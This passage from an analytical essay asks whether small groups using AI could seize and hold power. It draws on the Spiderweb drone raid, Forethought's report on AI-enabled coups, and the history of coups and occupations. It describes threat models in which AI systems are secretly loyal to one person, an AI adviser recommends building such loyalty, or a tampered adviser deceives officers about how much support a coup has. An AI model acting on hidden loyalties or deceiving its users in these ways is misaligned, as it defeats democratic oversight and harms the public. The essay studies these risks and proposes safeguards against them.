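| Ukrainian government sources | At least 13 destroyed |
| US officials | About 10 destroyed |
| Liang | 12 destroyed, of which 11 were bombers |
| The Insider | 12 to 14 bombers out of service, at least temporarily |

The estimates conflict less than they seem to, because an aircraft can be hit without being destroyed, and some of those hit may not have been fit to fly. The outside figures are probably closer to Russia's real loss. The Insider estimates that the raid removed about a fifth of the combat-ready bombers of the two types it hit. Russia cannot replace them because the factories stopped making those types decades ago. That is a large loss to inflict with drones that cost Ukraine perhaps $2,000 each, or about $234,000 in all, though that sum excludes the security service's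 year and a half of work.

CSIS's *How Ukraine’s Operation “Spider’s Web” Redefines Asymmetric Warfare* calls the raid a major blow to the bomber fleet. Russian attacks still increased afterward. The Insider found that Russia launched an average of about 90 drones and missiles a day in January 2025 and 140 a day in August. Most were drones, which do not need bombers, but Russia also fired more missiles from aircraft after the raid than before. The attacks might have grown faster without the raid, so these figures do not show that it had no effect.

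The more lasting damage came from Russia's own precautions. Russia moved many of its bombers to the Far East, some 8,000 kilometres from the war. A mission that used to take four or five hours now takes about 23, and The Insider estimates that the flying costs almost $500,000 instead of $100,000 or less. The main bomber's engines reportedly should not run for more than 200 hours a year, which allows eight or nine such missions. Yet Russia flew the bombers more often after the raid than before, accepting that they would wear out faster.

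The raid fits McRaven's theory well. The attackers had a decisive advantage only while Russia did not know they were there. Then the aircraft moved, and the same plan would not have worked again. The war continued, and in May 2026 Russia launched 1,567 drones and 56 missiles in what Zelenskyy described as its largest air attack so far.

Spiderweb is also weaker evidence for small teams than it appears, because a state security service planned it, the president supervised it, and a country with hundreds of drone makers supplied it. A private group could not have counted on a government to protect its members, or on an army to keep fighting after the raid.

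### Replacing the soldiers

In Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that AI could remove the need for allies. They are concerned with systems far beyond today's, which would surpass the best human experts in fields such as weapons design, strategy and hacking, and could also do physical work. With such systems, they argue, a head of state, a general or the head of an AI company might seize even an established democracy. They name three risk factors:

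- **Singular loyalty.** Institutions might replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey one leader.
- **Secret loyalty.** Developers might build systems that appear to serve an institution but are loyal to somebody else, and auditors might fail to notice.
- **Exclusive access.** A few people might have much better AI than everyone else, and use it for weapons, hacking, persuasion or planning.

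The first two risks require AI that acts, so an AI that only advises could not create either by itself, though it could help someone do so. In one of the report's hypothetical scenarios, the head of a government AI project worries that the military will misuse his technology. His AI adviser recommends building future systems to be secretly loyal to him, and he takes the advice.

Forethought describes several paths to a coup, and most of them depend on machines that can replace soldiers.

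| Path | What AI has to do | Would advice be enough? |
|---|---|---|
| A leader orders autonomous forces to seize power | Fight without human soldiers | No |
| Autonomous forces turn out to be secretly loyal to somebody else | Fight, and hide its loyalty | No |
| Somebody takes over a state's autonomous forces by hacking | Fight, after an attacker has taken control | No, because the state must already have such forces |
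| Somebody secretly builds a private force | Design, make and operate weapons | No |
| A conventional coup, or a leader who removes legal limits step by step | Advise on strategy, propaganda and law | Partly, because people still have to act on the advice |

Only the last row describes a sponsor with an oracle. Davidson calls the gradual version an executive coup and cites Venezuela as the clearest example of the whole process. An elected leader packs the courts and the legislature with supporters until nothing limits his power. An adviser could find weaknesses in the constitution, choose the order of steps and write the propaganda. But judges, officials and legislators would still have to go along with every step, as DOGE's defeats in court illustrate.

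In episode 46 of his podcast on AI safety research, Daniel Filan asked Davidson whether a leader could stage an executive coup with exclusive access to advanced AI but without loyal AI throughout the government and army. Davidson found that "a lot less clear". He thought the leader would most likely ask the AI how to get loyal systems into the army and government. Otherwise the plan would depend on superintelligence that could design overwhelming weapons and build them in a few automated factories. Yudkowsky's argument about commercial orders relies on much the same assumption.

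### Coups as a coordination problem

Until machines can replace soldiers, a military coup needs soldiers to cooperate, as Forethought acknowledges. But coups have succeeded with only a few battalions, units of several hundred soldiers each, when the plotters could keep other forces from intervening. Forethought counts more than 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010.

The political scientist Naunihal Singh explains in *Seizing Power* (2014) why a few battalions can be enough for a coup. Most soldiers do not want to fight their own army, so they choose a side based less on preference than on who they expect to win, and everyone else is making the same guess. The plotters therefore have to convince the rest of the army that they have already won, which is why they have often hurried to announce their victory on the radio.

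Suppose an officer would lose 10 by joining a coup that fails, because the penalty for treason is severe, and 2 by resisting one that succeeds. If he thinks the coup will succeed with probability p, his expected loss is 10 × (1 − p) from joining and 2 × p from resisting. Joining is the safer choice only when p is above 10/12, or about 83 per cent. An officer who thinks the chance is 20 per cent will stay loyal even if he dislikes the government. But if something raises everyone's estimate to 90 per cent, the whole army may change sides at once, although nobody's opinion of the government has changed.

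This explains why a minority can win and why coups are so rare in stable democracies, where almost everyone expects everyone else to refuse. Forethought makes the same point about soldiers' expectations. Singh also found that attempts led by the most senior officers succeed far more often than those from the lower ranks. Other officers are more likely to believe a chief of staff who claims the army's support, and a small team from outside would lack that credibility.

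In August 1991 the Soviet defence minister, the head of the KGB and several other senior officials tried to take over the Soviet Union. On paper they controlled nearly all of its armed forces, but important units would not act against the crowds in Moscow, and the coup collapsed within three days. A better plan might have helped, but they failed mainly because people stopped believing they would win.

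An adviser may help plotters most by influencing what the other side believes. In another of Forethought's scenarios, most officers rely on the same AI adviser, and plotters tamper with it so that it tells every officer the coup already has broad support. In Singh's terms, this changes everyone's estimate of p at once. The adviser could decide the outcome without taking any action itself. The danger comes from a whole army relying on one source of advice, and it would be smaller if officers used several independent systems.

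### Would better AI shrink the group?

Each person a plot needs might refuse to take part or report it. If a plot needs 20 people and each independently has a 20 per cent chance of refusing or reporting it, all 20 will go along with it about 1 per cent of the time. If AI reduces the number to five, the chance rises to 33 per cent. Grimes's formula also implies that a smaller group is less likely to leak the plot.

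This concern became less hypothetical in spring 2026, when Anthropic decided not to release Claude Mythos Preview to the public because the model could find and exploit weaknesses in software without help. Its Project Glasswing programme gave access to companies that run important systems, including Apple, Google and JPMorgan Chase, so that they could fix weaknesses before attackers exploited them. Some people who study coups argued that such models reduce the number of skilled people a group needs to disrupt a country's digital systems at a critical moment, and that other developers would soon have similar ones. Project Glasswing helps defenders, but on this view it also lets one company decide who gets that help.

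The argument is plausible for disruption and much weaker for seizing power. Shutting down a government's computers does not make its police obey the attackers. Forethought's hacking path assumes that armies have already deployed many machines that can fight without people. Until they do, better hacking mainly helps plotters confuse the other side. That matters in Singh's theory, but the plotters would still need soldiers. Mythos could also act on its own, whereas a sponsor whose AI could only advise would need people able to do the hacking.

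Persuasion could also shrink the group. Davidson told Filan he had been surprised by an experiment in which an AI argued with strangers on Reddit and was more persuasive than nearly all the human participants. He expected strategic planning to improve later than persuasion, because AI gets less useful feedback on long political plans. However, a stranger risks nothing by changing his mind online, while an officer who joins a coup risks prison or death. The officer therefore has good reason to be suspicious of anyone who tries to recruit him.

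The strongest criticism of the coup scenarios is that other people will have powerful AI too. Forethought agrees that a takeover would still be difficult if everyone had similar capabilities. Much of its case therefore depends on a few people getting far ahead. This has not happened among released models. Meta's best, for instance, is nearly level with Anthropic's. But companies use new models internally for months before releasing them, and Forethought expects this gap to matter more once AI does most AI research.

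Filan also asked why arms manufacturers have not staged coups with their own aircraft. Davidson knew of no such case. He replied that manufacturers need soldiers to operate their weapons and that several companies supply each army. A country could choose to keep both of these protections.

### Safeguards

The main safeguards Forethought proposes are meant to preserve the protections that human soldiers and rival suppliers now provide. Developers would train AI systems to follow the law and to refuse to help with secret loyalties, and independent auditors would check for such loyalties. Security rules would bind senior executives as well as junior staff. Armies would buy AI from several companies, and no one person would control enough autonomous weapons to stage a coup. Governments would avoid putting all advanced AI development into one project unless they had to in order to reduce other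 risks.

The most relevant safeguard for advice is to share access to it. Forethought recommends that developers release strategic and general reasoning abilities to the public where possible, because most uses are beneficial and wide access stops any one group from gaining a large lead. Where public release would be dangerous, it recommends that developers give the same access to employees, auditors and legislators of all parties. The plotters' opponents could then use advice of the same quality to find a response, though a good plan would still be of some use.

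Making AI obedient does not solve the problem. As Filan pointed out, a robot army that does exactly what a president wants is aligned with the president, and that is what makes the coup possible. Forethought therefore wants AI to refuse unlawful orders. Critics can reply that the law is often unclear in a constitutional crisis, when a refusal would matter most, and Forethought admits it has no complete answer. It also admits that a powerful leader could remove many of the safeguards, but it still expects them to prevent some attempts, because many people would seize power only if an easy opportunity arose.

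### Taking power and holding it

A group can take a capital in a day, but to hold the country it needs police who turn up, officials who collect taxes, companies that keep supplying food and electricity, and a public that mostly obeys without being forced. In 1995, James Quinlivan, a mathematician at the research organisation RAND, compared the sizes of occupying and policing forces. He found that peaceful populations needed one to four police officers per 1,000 people, while hard cases such as Northern Ireland needed about 20 soldiers and police per 1,000.

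These figures are rough, and other researchers dispute how well they predict success. In a country of ten million people, two per 1,000 is 20,000 and 20 per 1,000 is 200,000, so by this measure a government needs about 180,000 fewer people when it has the public's consent. A ruler who took power with a few battalions has to win that consent, find the extra people or lose control.

Davidson mentions a military government in Ghana that gave power back to civilians because so many parts of society were dissatisfied with it. He does not name it, but the regime that took over in 1972 fits his description. Doctors, lawyers and other professionals went on strike against it in 1977. Its own officers replaced its leader in 1978, junior soldiers overthrew his successor, and an elected president took office in September 1979. Myanmar's army, which had far more than a few battalions, took power in a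 single morning in February 2021. Resistance grew into a civil war, and by 2024 the army had lost control of large parts of the country. Sierra Leone's elected government also fell soon after Executive Outcomes left.

Small groups of outsiders can sometimes hold what they take, as the conquistadors did. In Mexico and Peru they kept much of the existing system, and local lords went on collecting tribute and organising labour. Even so, Manco Inca, whom the Spaniards had installed as a puppet emperor, rebelled in 1536 and destroyed four columns of Spanish reinforcements. Spain took another 36 years to end the last resistance. Goa, one of Afonso's ports, was easier to hold because it was small and had a harbour, and Portugal kept it until 1961.

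AI that can act might let a ruler keep power for a very long time with very few people. Forethought argues that a ruler with AI workers could ignore strikes, and that a government living on the revenue of AI companies would depend less on taxpayers, as some oil states do. An AI that only gives advice would help much less, because it could not patrol streets or collect taxes. It could still help a new government win over the civil service, avoid unpopular decisions and notice a rebellion early, which would reduce the force the government needed.

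World domination would require all this everywhere. At Quinlivan's rate for hard cases, 20 per 1,000 people, controlling about eight billion people would take some 160 million soldiers and police. Even at two per 1,000, it would take 16 million. A sponsor with only an adviser and a small team would have to recruit nearly all of them from the people it had just conquered.
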